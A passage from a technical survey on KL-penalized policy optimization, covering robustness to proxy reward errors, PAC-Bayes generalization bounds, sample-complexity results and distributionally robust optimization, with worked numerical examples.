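With a moderate penalty of β = 0.5, the agent earns 50% more than π0, mostly by taking the good action more often. But a developer who chose β to get the best guarantee would pick about 14 and gain almost nothing over π0. The guarantee is weaker at β = 0.5 because it allows for a policy that takes the disastrous action far more often than the agent does. So in this case the inequality supports having a penalty but is a poor guide to choosing β.

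In other cases, the guarantee gives no reason to use a penalty. This happens when, among the actions π0 takes, the error is independent of the true reward and light-tailed enough for every average to be finite. The expected exponential of U/β then splits into a product, the error term cancels, and the guarantee for the optimal policy becomes β log E_π0[exp(V/β)]. This rises as β falls, so the weakest penalty gives the best guarantee. The penalty is worth having when overrated actions tend to be worse than the rest, as in the table, or when errors are heavy-tailed.

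Normal distributions give a similarly extreme answer. Let U and U − V be normal under π0 with variances s² and σ², and let the average error be zero. The guarantee for the optimal policy is then

E_π0[V] + (s² − σ²)/(2β).

No intermediate β gives the best guarantee, because the guarantee improves as β shrinks if the proxy's scores vary more than its errors do, and otherwise the agent should stay at π0.

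### Five versions of the result

Several groups have found versions of this duality, and they differ in how they limit the adversary. Ortega and Lee set no limit but charge a price. In a slightly rescaled form, their adversary minimizes

E_π[r − Δ] + β·(E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] − 1).

The minimizing error is again β log(π/π0). The adversary's penalty is zero there, so the penalized adversary and the one confined to the robust set choose the same error. Ortega and Lee conclude that an agent that randomizes is protecting itself against unwelcome changes in its payoffs. They treat only a single decision because, they argue, a sequence of decisions can always be reduced to one choice of policy at the start.

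Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, treat sequences directly and allow a much wider class of objectives. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that maximizing any concave function of those frequencies (given a continuity condition) is equivalent to maximizing expected reward against an adversary who is penalized for changing the reward. This holds because a concave function is the minimum of the linear functions that lie above it, and a linear function of the frequencies is an expected reward plus a constant. The theorem also covers imitation of an expert and pure exploration, where there is no reward to begin with.

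They also prove that the resulting policy is optimal, in the ordinary unpenalized sense, for the worst-case reward. For the entropy penalty, among others, this does not distinguish it from other policies, because every policy is optimal for that reward. They show that the worst-case reward for acting in a state is the value of that state minus the discounted expected value of the next one. When these rewards are added up over time, the intermediate values cancel and leave the value of the starting state, whatever the agent does, just as every policy earns 0.62 when both altered rewards are 0.62.

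Eysenbach and Levine, whose result about altered dynamics was discussed earlier, first prove a theorem about altered rewards. Their agent receives a bonus for entropy instead of a penalty for leaving π0, so their set of reward errors doesn't depend on a reference policy. An error Δ is in the set if the sum of exp(Δ(a)/β) over the actions is at most 1, where β is the coefficient on the bonus.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that reproduces its worst case. For example, if the reward errors across actions form a vector of length at most α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. Part of the motivation is that using the penalty is faster than solving for the worst case. On a five-by-five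 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds without it.

To obtain the KL penalty this way, Derman and colleagues need a set that depends on the policy. Each action's error can be anything up to β log(π(a)/π0(a)), independently of the others. The worst case is the same as before, but the set is smaller, and the agent changes which errors are possible by changing its policy. Such a set is hard to interpret as a description of a reward model's errors, since those don't depend on which policy the agent later adopts. The set in Brekelmans and colleagues avoids this problem, and it is the union of Derman and colleagues' sets over all possible policies.

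| Work | Objective | Limit on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Lee | KL penalty, one decision | Exponential price for each error |
| Husain and colleagues | Any concave objective | Price that depends on the objective |
| Eysenbach and Levine | Entropy bonus | Sum of exp(Δ/β) at most 1 |
| Derman and colleagues | Penalty derived from a chosen set | For KL, Δ at most β log(π/π0) for each action |
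| Brekelmans and colleagues | KL and related penalties | For KL, average of exp(Δ/β) under π0 at most 1 |

In problems with many steps, Brekelmans and colleagues apply their condition separately in each state, so an adversary who lowers the reward of one action must raise the reward of another action in the same state. This rules out the case where the reward function overrates every action in some state. The omission is serious because an agent may go out of its way to reach such a state.

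The proxy guarantee covers that case if we apply it to whole trajectories instead of single actions. If the dynamics are the same for both policies, the transition probabilities cancel from the ratio of a trajectory's probability under π to its probability under π0. The KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories is therefore the expected sum of the per-step penalties. The guarantee then holds for total reward, with an error term that averages over the trajectories π0 produces. It also assumes that the dynamics don't change after training.

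### Does a stronger penalty give more protection?

Eysenbach and Levine report in an appendix that the set of rewards covered by their guarantee shrinks as the entropy coefficient rises, so more regularization makes the agent less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite for the KL penalty, whose robust set grows with β.

Both calculations are correct. With n actions and a uniform π0, the entropy objective equals the KL objective plus β log n. The extra constant has no effect on the policy, but it raises the reward that the guarantee promises, and fewer altered rewards can meet the higher promise. The two-action example shows how far apart the promises are:

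| β | Probability of the better action | Worst altered reward, KL penalty | Worst altered reward, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 3.30 |

The original rewards were 0 and 1, so under the entropy bonus the "worst" rewards are better than the originals. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the entropy bonus protects only against increases in reward, and that the set of rewards it protects against doesn't contain the original reward. They recommend treating an entropy bonus as a KL penalty toward a uniform policy, which fixes both problems. This seems right, since a policy doesn't need protection against a reward that is better than expected everywhere.

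Raising β enlarges the KL set but lowers the promised reward, which falls from 0.83 to 0.53 in the table. The set grows because β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] falls toward the average error E_π0[Δ], so errors that failed the condition at a small β can pass it at a larger one. For a very large β, the set includes every error whose average under π0 is negative, and the agent protects itself by copying π0. Eysenbach and Levine make the related point that an agent robust to everything would often have to do nothing.

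Whether the stronger penalty helps depends on the proxy's errors. If the true rewards are 0 and −1, raising β from 0.25 to 4 improves the agent's true expected reward from −0.98 to −0.56. If the proxy is correct, the same change lowers it from 0.98 to 0.56.

### What the experiments test

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary in a small grid world. The agent gets 5 for picking up a pill, loses 1 for stepping in water and gets nothing otherwise. They train it at several regularization strengths with a discount factor of 0.99, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. They then compute the worst errors, β log(π/π0), for every move in every square under each policy.

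In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, toward the goal, and raises the reward for moving up or down toward the water. With a strong penalty the changes are large, and the agent's guaranteed value is low. With a weak one the agent hardly departs from a single fixed route, and the policy is robust only to small changes. The researchers also confirm that the altered values are equal across the actions in each square. (Equality can fail with other penalties. Under a chi-squared penalty, for example, the agent may drop an action entirely, and that action's altered reward can then be lower than the rest.)

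The grid world shows what the theory predicts, but it doesn't test whether a penalized agent copes with a wrong reward. The altered rewards come from the formula, and no one ran the agent with a reward that was wrong for some other reason.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiment on reward robustness has a similar limitation. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, with and without an entropy bonus, and then scored each agent on the worst reward in its set. Both kinds of agent did well on the original reward, but only those with the bonus did well on the worst case. However, the worst-case reward for a policy π is r − β log π, whose average is the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy. The agents with the bonus had been trained to maximize this same quantity. The experiment therefore confirms that the training worked and that the bonus reduced reward only slightly on these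 tasks, but it is weak evidence about reward errors that arise in practice.

### Is the result trivial?

These equivalences are easy to obtain because almost any sensible way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. Showing that the KL penalty is optimal against some adversary is therefore no reason to prefer it to another penalty, or to no penalty at all.

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the papers. Husain and colleagues assume only concavity and continuity. Ortega and Lee remark that for any given policy, one can construct an objective that it optimizes. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of rewards, an agent with an entropy bonus will adopt a policy with the best worst case over the collection if its reward is the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities. Writing down this reward requires already knowing that policy. The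 KL result also holds for every π0, even a reckless one.

The set needs its own justification, which depends on whether E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, or a looser limit on the same quantity, describes the errors that a developer has reason to expect. Other descriptions of the errors lead to different policies. If the developer knows only that each score is within ε of the truth, the worst case lowers every reward by ε, and the robust agent takes the highest-scoring action with no penalty. If the developer instead limits the length of the error vector, as Derman and colleagues do, the robust agent in the two-action example always takes the better action when the limit is 1 and takes it 69 percent of the time when the limit is 2.

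Developers can reasonably defend the KL set when they have trained or checked the proxy on the reference policy's own behavior. They then have grounds to think that large overestimates are rare among the actions π0 takes, but they have little information about the actions it almost never takes. The KL set matches this knowledge because it limits errors tightly for common actions and loosely for rare ones. The choice of β is then an empirical question, since β determines how quickly overestimates must become rarer as they get larger.

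A developer can try to check the condition by sampling actions from π0, having people judge them carefully, and averaging exp((U − V)/β), but a few large errors can dominate that average. Suppose the proxy overrates one action in a thousand by 10 and is otherwise right. At β = 1 the error term is 3.1, but a sample of a thousand actions has a 37 percent chance of containing no overrated action, in which case the estimated error is zero. At β = 5 the error term is only 0.03, so missing the overrated actions matters much less. The term is therefore hardest to estimate when the penalty is weak, which is also when the agent is most likely to find the overrated actions.

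The case for the exponential form itself is weaker. Large overestimates may be rare without their probability falling exponentially as they get larger, and a slower decline calls for a different penalty.

A more direct approach is to list the likely reward errors first and then look for a reward that protects against them. Eysenbach and Levine try this on ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions. They search for a single reward whose robust set contains all five candidates, and give it to an agent with an entropy bonus. On average, the agent achieves 91 percent of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60 percent for choosing at random and 56 percent for optimizing the lowest candidate reward for each action. The researchers fixed the candidate rewards before choosing what the agent would optimize, so they were protecting against errors they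 had already specified. A developer who picks β for other reasons and works out the robust set afterward learns which errors the policy can tolerate, but not whether the reward model's errors are among them.

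## PAC-Bayes bounds: the same inequality applied to sampling error

The guarantee for a proxy reward contains an error term that a developer usually has to estimate. When the error is due only to random sampling, PAC-Bayes bounds limit that term in advance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

Suppose a learner chooses among hypotheses h, which are prediction rules such as neural networks with particular weights. Each hypothesis has a true average loss L(h) and an observed average loss L̂(h) on n samples, where the loss on any one sample lies between 0 and 1. Because of the optimizer's curse, the lowest observed loss tends to understate the true loss of the hypothesis that achieved it. A PAC-Bayes bound limits this understatement for a learner who draws a hypothesis at random from a distribution Q. The bound compares Q with a prior ν, a distribution over hypotheses that the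 learner fixes before seeing the samples.

### Deriving the bound

Start with the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with ν as the nominal distribution and f = t(L − L̂) for some positive number t. For every Q,

t·E_Q[L − L̂] ≤ KL(Q||ν) + log E_ν[exp(t(L − L̂))].

The last term does not contain Q, so the learner may pick Q after studying the samples.

The next step is to bound that term. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any one hypothesis and n independent samples, the average of exp(t(L − L̂)) over all possible samples is at most exp(t²/(8n)). This bound also holds after averaging over ν, because it is the same for every hypothesis and ν does not depend on the samples.

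A particular sample may be worse than average, but Markov's inequality controls how often. A nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, E_ν[exp(t(L − L̂))] is at most exp(t²/(8n))/δ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives, for all Q at once,

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + (KL(Q||ν) + log(1/δ))/t + t/(8n).

Alquier credits this version essentially to Olivier Catoni.

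For 95 percent confidence, log(1/δ) is about 3. If Q is 2 nats from the prior, the bound allows the following gaps between true and observed loss:

| Samples n | t | KL and confidence term | Sampling term t/(8n) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

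The best t, √(8n(KL(Q||ν) + log(1/δ))), makes the two terms equal. The gap is then √((KL(Q||ν) + log(1/δ))/(2n)), so a hundred times as many samples make it ten times smaller.

The learner can't use this formula for t directly, because the bound requires t to be fixed before the samples are drawn, and the formula contains KL(Q||ν), which depends on the samples through Q. One remedy is to list m candidate values in advance and replace log(1/δ) with log(m/δ), which lets the learner pick the best candidate afterward. With ten candidates, the gap at n = 1,000 rises from 0.05 to about 0.06.

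### The Gibbs posterior

Only E_Q[L̂] + KL(Q||ν)/t depends on Q. Minimizing it is the same problem as KL-penalized choice, with −L̂ as the reward, ν as the reference and β = 1/t. The solution is therefore a tilt of the prior toward low observed loss,

Q*(h) = ν(h) exp(−t·L̂(h)) / Z.

Statisticians call Q* the Gibbs posterior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and t = n, the formula is Bayes' rule, although that loss can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. At t = 200, an observed loss lower by 0.01 multiplies a hypothesis's odds against another by exp(2), or about 7.4. At t = 2,000, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 485 million.

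The Gibbs posterior minimizes the bound, but often by very little. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior probability and observed losses of 0.30 and 0.32. At t = 200, the Gibbs posterior puts probability 0.982 on the better one. Putting all the probability on that hypothesis raises the bound by only 0.00009. Alquier similarly notes that, under a uniform prior over M hypotheses, the Gibbs posterior and the hypothesis with the lowest observed loss have the same guarantee, which is √(log(M/δ)/(2n)) above the lowest observed loss. The divergence from a uniform prior is the same whichever hypothesis gets all the probability, so the KL term can't change how the hypotheses rank.

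The penalty matters more when the prior is uneven. At t = 200, a hypothesis with prior probability 0.001 has a lower bound on its loss than one with prior probability 0.1 only if its observed loss is lower by more than 0.023.

### From hypotheses to policies

In the generalization argument for KL-penalized choice, actions are the hypotheses and the reference policy π0 is the prior. As with the proxy guarantee, the KL-penalized policy then has the highest guaranteed reward.

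In some problems this is exactly right. Suppose a newspaper has 50 possible headlines and an initial preference π0 among them. It asks 1,000 randomly chosen readers to rate all 50 on a scale from 0 to 1, then picks a distribution from which to draw the headline. Each headline is a hypothesis that all 1,000 readers have tested. With t = 200, optimizing the bound gives KL-penalized choice with β = 0.005.

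The argument requires independent samples from the distribution of responses the reward model will score. When a language model is trained from human feedback, however, the reward model usually learns from earlier policies' responses, as Tang and colleagues point out. More ratings of those responses reduce sampling error but not this distribution shift. The ratings are also spread unevenly across responses. If π0 gives a response once in 1,000 times, a sample of 1,000 ratings contains about one rating of it, whereas each headline had 1,000.

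The penalty on actions loosens the bound on sampling error in Tang and colleagues' analysis. Training algorithms estimate the penalty from log(π/π0) on sampled responses, often clipping this log-ratio to lie between −c and c. With clipping, the bound for a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1 contains a factor of 1 + 2βc. For 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1 and c = 10, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 0.21, compared with 0.07 without the penalty.

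The requirement that the prior be chosen without the samples is easier to meet. The reference policy is usually an earlier model, which meets it if it was not trained on the samples in the bound. The requirement matters because a learner could otherwise set the prior equal to Q after training. The KL term would then vanish, and at n = 1,000 the formula would bound the gap by 0.039, even for a rule that had only memorized the samples.

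If a second sample played no part in training, we can validly set the prior equal to Q when evaluating on it, and the gap of 0.039 is a valid guarantee. The KL term therefore accounts for using the same samples to choose a hypothesis and to evaluate it. A developer with a large enough held-out test set can certify a finished policy without any KL term, though this doesn't help find the policy.

### Distributions over hypotheses and over actions

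A language model's policy responds to many prompts, so the hypothesis in a PAC-Bayes bound is the whole rule for responding, such as a set of network weights. The bound increases with the divergence between two distributions over such rules, while the training penalty increases with the average divergence between two distributions over responses.

The second divergence can't replace the first, because it is never larger and may be much smaller. Drawing a rule from Q and applying it to a prompt gives a distribution over responses, and doing the same with ν gives another. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same operation to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the two response distributions is therefore at most KL(Q||ν) for any prompt.

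Suppose there are 10,000 possible prompts, and both the policy and π0 choose the response to each one independently. If the policy is 2 nats from π0 on every prompt, the divergence in the training penalty is 2 nats. But the divergence between their distributions over complete rules, which assign a response to every prompt, is 20,000 nats. At n = 1,000 the PAC-Bayes gap is then about 3.2, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Keeping the average divergence per response small therefore doesn't ensure that the policy generalizes to new prompts.

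*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) shows what a useful bound for a language model requires, using tasks in which a program can check the answer, so the reward involves no learned proxy. The prior favors changes to the model's weights that have a short description. A change that takes C bits to write down has a prior probability of roughly 2^(−C), so choosing it adds about 0.69 nats per bit to the KL term.

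A further problem is that the distribution of the responses depends on the hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues solve this by rewriting how the model samples each token, or unit of text. They add suitable random noise to every candidate token's score and choose the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. The prompts and the noise are independent of the weights, so the usual derivation applies.

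To keep the description short, they train a large "teacher" update by reinforcement learning, train a "student" update with very few parameters to imitate it, and then round those parameters. The student keeps 84 to 97 percent of the performance of standard fine-tuning and is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy and exceeds the original model's by 9 to 51 percent.

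The bound is small mainly because the update is compressed. With 10,000 training prompts and 100 responses to each, the paper's formula allows a gap of about 0.07 at 95 percent confidence for an update of 100 bits. For an update 14,796 times as long, the allowed gap would exceed 7, which is uninformative because rewards range from 0 to 1. The bound holds however the teacher was trained, and it doesn't require a KL penalty on the student's responses. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can generalize, but it supports using updates with short descriptions rather than staying close to a reference policy.

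Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, first released in October 2025, study simulated robots. Each step of a robot's run depends on the one before, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the steps. They use a version for dependent data that includes a mixing time τ, which measures how long the process takes to forget its starting point. For T runs of H steps, a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in expected return is at most

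√( τ·(KL(Q||ν) + log(√2/δ))·(1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) ).

Here too, Q and ν are distributions over network weights. In earlier bounds of this kind, the number of samples needed grew as (1 − γ)^(−4), which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. The new bound reduces this factor to (1 − γ)^(−1), which is 100. It also doesn't require choosing t, because the proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the square of the error.

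Zitouni and colleagues use 100 runs of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and 90 percent confidence. If the KL term is 2 nats, the formula gives a gap of 4.8 for a mixing time of τ = 10 and 48 for τ = 1,000, compared with a highest possible return of about 99. They have to estimate τ, and an estimate that is too low makes the guarantee tighter than is justified.

Over a million training steps, their algorithm adjusts Q every 20,000 steps to improve the bound. On four tasks it performed about as well as the standard method it builds on, and the guaranteed return rose as the policies improved. On one task, where a two-legged "cheetah" learns to run, the bound became informative within 100,000 steps.

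The details weaken the case for the KL term, however. The algorithm repeatedly moves the prior toward the current Q, because otherwise the divergence grows so large that it hinders learning. This is valid when each guarantee uses fresh runs. But the published procedure also sets aside some of those runs and computes the guarantee on them after adjusting Q on the rest, so it could have used a bound with no KL term. The proof may also have a gap. The method reweights each run to correct for differences between the policy that produced it and the policy being evaluated. The proof assumes that changing one step affects the reweighted return no more than the plain return, which is doubtful because the weight multiplies the rewards from every step.

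### Whether the bound can guide the choice of β

A valid bound can still be too loose to determine how strong the penalty should be. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible between 0 and 1. Suppose each loss is either 0 or 1 and every hypothesis has a true loss of 0.01. With n = 1,000 and a KL term of 2 nats, replacing Hoeffding's bound with the exact exponential moment raises the best t from 200 to about 1,700. The bound on the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.008, and the penalty that minimizes the bound becomes more than eight times weaker, so most of the original penalty came from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality.

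Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, the t that minimizes it will probably not perform well. This is a problem for a learner who uses the Gibbs posterior, which depends on t, but not for one who picks the hypothesis with the lowest observed loss, since t is then used only in the analysis.

The derivation also doesn't single out KL divergence. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, observe that most PAC-Bayes bounds use the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and they collect similar inequalities for other divergences. One replaces the KL term with the chi-squared divergence χ²(Q||ν), the average under ν of (Q/ν − 1)². It gives

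E_Q[L − L̂] ≤ √((χ²(Q||ν) + 1)·E_ν[(L − L̂)²]).

The χ² version needs only a finite average squared error, whereas the KL version needs a finite exponential moment. For bounded losses, KL usually gives the better guarantee. If the KL divergence is 2 nats, for example, χ² + 1 is at least exp(2), or about 7.4. With 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, using Markov's inequality on the squared error then bounds the gap by 0.19 at best, compared with 0.05 for KL. A learner with unbounded losses might reasonably use another penalty.

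### How many samples does penalized learning need?

Theorists have also analyzed KL-penalized learning without PAC-Bayes bounds, by working out how many samples a learner needs to get within ε of the maximum of E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π0). These results show a more specific statistical benefit of the KL penalty.

By the Donsker–Varadhan identity, a policy π falls short of that maximum by β·KL(π||π*), where π* is the optimal policy. If a learner computes its policy from estimated rewards with small errors e(a), the shortfall is approximately Var_π*(e)/(2β). In the example where π0 takes two actions equally often, the rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 1, overestimating the better action's reward by 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.001. The squared error of an estimate from n samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the number of samples needed to reduce the shortfall to ε grows as 1/(βε).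 Without a KL penalty, a small error can reverse the ranking of two actions, and the number grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.01 and β = 1, ignoring constants, the learner needs 100 samples with the penalty and 10,000 without it.

This benefit applies to the penalized objective. In the two-action example, the optimal penalized policy has an expected reward of 0.73, while always taking the better action earns 1. If a is the best action, the optimal penalized policy is guaranteed to earn within β·log(1/π0(a)) of the highest reward, so a learner who wants to get within ε of that reward must use a weak penalty, with β roughly proportional to ε. Substituting this β into 1/(βε) gives 1/ε² again. The KL penalty speeds up learning by replacing the original problem with an easier one, which is useful only if the learner has another reason to stay near π0.

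The faster rate also depends on what the data cover. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who has only records of past decisions, each with a situation, an action drawn from π0 and a noisy reward. Earlier work achieved the 1/ε rate only when the records were informative about every action. Zhao and colleagues achieve it under single-policy coverage, where the records need only be informative about the actions that π* takes.

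To do so, they add pessimism by subtracting a margin from each estimated reward, with a larger margin where the records are less informative. This helps because the shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared error under some policy between the learner's policy and π*, and the records may not cover that policy. If every estimate is below the true reward, this average is largest under π* itself, which the records do cover. Pessimism is a form of worst-case reasoning about rewards, so this result depends on both the KL penalty and a separate robust adjustment.

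Zhao and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty. In the hardest cases, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio π*(a)/π0(a). For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio can be as high as exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With a chi-squared penalty, they get the 1/ε rate without pessimism or a coverage condition, because that penalty keeps the policy closer to π0. In their simulations, the shortfall under the KL penalty depended on how well π0 covered good actions, while under the chi-squared penalty it hardly did once the sample was reasonably large.

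The 1/ε rate also holds without exponential tilting. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reverses the arguments of the KL penalty, making it β·KL(π0||π). The optimal policy is then π(a) = β·π0(a)/(c − r(a)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-action example, this policy takes the better action with probability 0.71, compared with 0.73 for the exponential tilt. The paper obtains the 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage, again using pessimism. It also proves that the 1/ε² rate returns when the penalty is weak.

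*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves a comparable rate without pessimism for games between two players with opposed interests. It instead assumes broader coverage, in which the data are informative about every strategy that either player might use against the other's equilibrium strategy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) analyzes decisions over H steps, with a learner that updates its estimate of each action's long-term value one record at a time. It proves the 1/ε rate without pessimism under single-policy coverage, but its bound on the number of samples includes a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about ten trillion for five steps and β = 1. This is an upper bound, so a learner may need far fewer samples in practice. Adding pessimism removes the factor and keeps the 1/ε rate.

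## Sampling error or distribution shift: the size and direction of the KL term

More data from the same source reduces sampling error but not distribution shift, so only protection against sampling error should weaken as data accumulate. Checking whether the protection from a KL ball or KL penalty weakens with sample size therefore helps in judging which of the two it is for.

### How fast the ball should shrink

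Suppose the project's nominal success rate of 0.9 was observed in n trials. For large n, a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound on the true rate lies 1.645 standard errors below 0.9, at 0.9 − 1.645·0.3/√n. The lowest success rate within a KL ball of small radius ρ is about 0.9 − 0.3·√(2ρ). The two values agree when ρ is about 1.35/n.

| Trials n | Radius 1.35/n | Worst case at that radius | Worst case at radius 0.1 |
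|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0135 | 0.847 | 0.743 |
| 1,000 | 0.00135 | 0.884 | 0.743 |
| 10,000 | 0.000135 | 0.895 | 0.743 |

DRO becomes less cautious as the radius shrinks. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the nominal distribution converges to the true one and the radius goes to zero, DRO eventually reduces to maximizing expected reward under the true distribution. Someone who worries that next year's customers will differ from this year's has no reason to shrink the radius as trials accumulate, because 10,000 trials with this year's customers provide little more information about that difference than 100 do.

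*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses the ball to guard against sampling error. The ball contains every distribution whose chi-squared divergence from the observed data is at most c/n, where c depends on the desired confidence but not on n. If the losses are bounded and vary enough, the worst-case average loss is exactly the observed average plus √(2c·Var/n), a multiple of the standard error. Minimizing this worst-case loss is a convex problem whenever the loss is convex, whereas adding the square-root term to the observed average directly usually gives a non-convex problem, which is hard to solve.

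Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with high probability, the true loss of the chosen option exceeds its worst-case loss by at most a constant times c/n. If some option has both a low loss and a low variance, the gap between the chosen option and the best one also shrinks roughly as 1/n. In one of their examples it shrinks as log(n)/n, compared with 1/√n for picking the option with the lowest observed loss. In their classification experiments, the method does better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. In some classical estimation problems, it adds a bias of order 1/√n that the ordinary estimate lacks.

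So DRO used against sampling error becomes a penalty on variable outcomes, with no reference policy.

### The same test for a KL penalty

If an agent's KL penalty is there because of sampling error, β should fall as data accumulate. In the previous section's PAC-Bayes bound, β was 1/t, and the best t grew in proportion to √n. If the penalty is there because the reward model is wrong in ways that more of the same data won't correct, β should level off.

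The guarantee for a proxy reward shows both patterns. Suppose the reward for each action is an average of n ratings with standard deviation 1, so that its sampling error has variance 1/n. Suppose the raters also share a bias that varies from action to action, with mean zero and standard deviation b under π0. If both errors are normal and independent, the total error has variance s² = b² + 1/n. Ignoring the allowance for an unlucky sample, the guarantee limits the average overestimate under a policy 2 nats from π0 to

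2β + s²/(2β),

which is lowest at β = s/2.

| Ratings per action | Best β, no bias | Best β, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |

With 100 ratings per action, the two values of β are close, so it is hard to infer the penalty's purpose from its strength at a single sample size. With a million ratings per action, the values differ by a factor of 100. If a developer collects many more ratings of the reference policy's responses and sees no reason to weaken the penalty, they must be worried about something other than sampling error.

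The test depends on which data the developer adds. More careful raters would reduce b. Ratings of the new policy's responses could also reduce it, if the reward model makes errors because it wasn't trained on such responses. If b falls, the reward-error explanation also allows a weaker penalty. A possible change in users' questions doesn't justify keeping β fixed, since a penalty on the policy doesn't protect against that change.

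For a small radius ρ, the adversary's multiplier λ is about σ/√(2ρ), so it grows as √n when ρ shrinks as 1/n. More data increases the adversary's penalty for tilting and reduces the agent's penalty for departing from π0.

### The highest estimate that rarely disappoints

So far, the reasons for defining the ball by KL divergence have been tractability and Strzalecki's axioms. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) gives a statistical argument. A decision-maker sees n independent observations of an outcome with finitely many possible values and must predict an option's expected reward (the paper uses costs). The prediction can be any continuous function of the observed frequencies, and the decision-maker is disappointed if the true expected reward is lower.

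The observed average is a poor prediction by this standard. By the central limit theorem, it is too high about half the time, however large the sample. Van Parys and colleagues require instead that the probability of disappointment fall at least as fast as exp(−ρn), whatever the true distribution is. Among all predictions that meet this requirement, they look for the highest, and they prove that it is

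min { E_Q[r] : KL(P||Q) ≤ ρ },

where P is now the distribution of observed frequencies. No other prediction that meets the requirement is higher for any data set. Nothing in the requirement mentions worst cases or KL divergence, so this is a stronger argument for a KL ball than convenience.

Sanov's theorem uses KL divergence to approximate the probability of unrepresentative data. If the true distribution is Q, a particular sequence of n observations with frequencies P has probability equal to the product of Q(x)^(nP(x)) over the outcomes. There are roughly exp(nH) sequences with those frequencies, where H is the entropy of P. Multiplying the two gives about exp(−n·KL(P||Q)). The probability that the frequencies fall in some set therefore decays at a rate equal to the smallest KL(P||Q) over P in the set. For example, if the true success rate is 0.718, the probability of observing a rate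 of 0.9 or more decays as exp(−0.1n). At n = 30 this expression equals 5 percent. It differs from the exact probability of 1.6 percent because the theorem gives only the exponential rate.

The worst-case prediction meets the requirement because it can disappoint only if the true distribution Q lies outside the ball. Otherwise the minimum would have included Q. Disappointment therefore requires KL(P||Q) to exceed ρ, and by Sanov's theorem the probability of this decays at least as fast as exp(−ρn). The event KL(P||Q) > ρ is the same for every option, so the guarantee also holds for whichever option looks best after the data arrive, which protects against the optimizer's curse.

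No higher prediction works. Suppose a rival prediction is higher at some frequencies P₀. Moving the worst-case distribution for P₀ slightly toward P₀ brings its divergence just below ρ, and a small enough move keeps its expected reward below the rival prediction. If this new distribution is the true one, the rival prediction exceeds the true expected reward whenever the observed frequencies are close to P₀. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of this decays more slowly than exp(−ρn), so the rival prediction violates the requirement.

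The theorem concerns sampling error, yet its radius does not shrink. The reason is that the requirement becomes stricter as data accumulate. With 10,000 trials and ρ = 0.1, the probability of disappointment is below exp(−1000), but the prediction for a project with an observed success rate of 0.9 is still only 0.72. Few people would pay that much for such certainty. Someone content with a 5 percent chance of disappointment could use a radius of log(20)/n, or 0.0003, and predict about 0.89. (For 0/1 rewards, a Chernoff bound limits the probability to exp(−ρn) at every sample size. The general bound for d possible outcomes has an extra factor of (n + 1)^d, and at ρ = 0.1 it takes about 127 trials to fall below 5 percent.)

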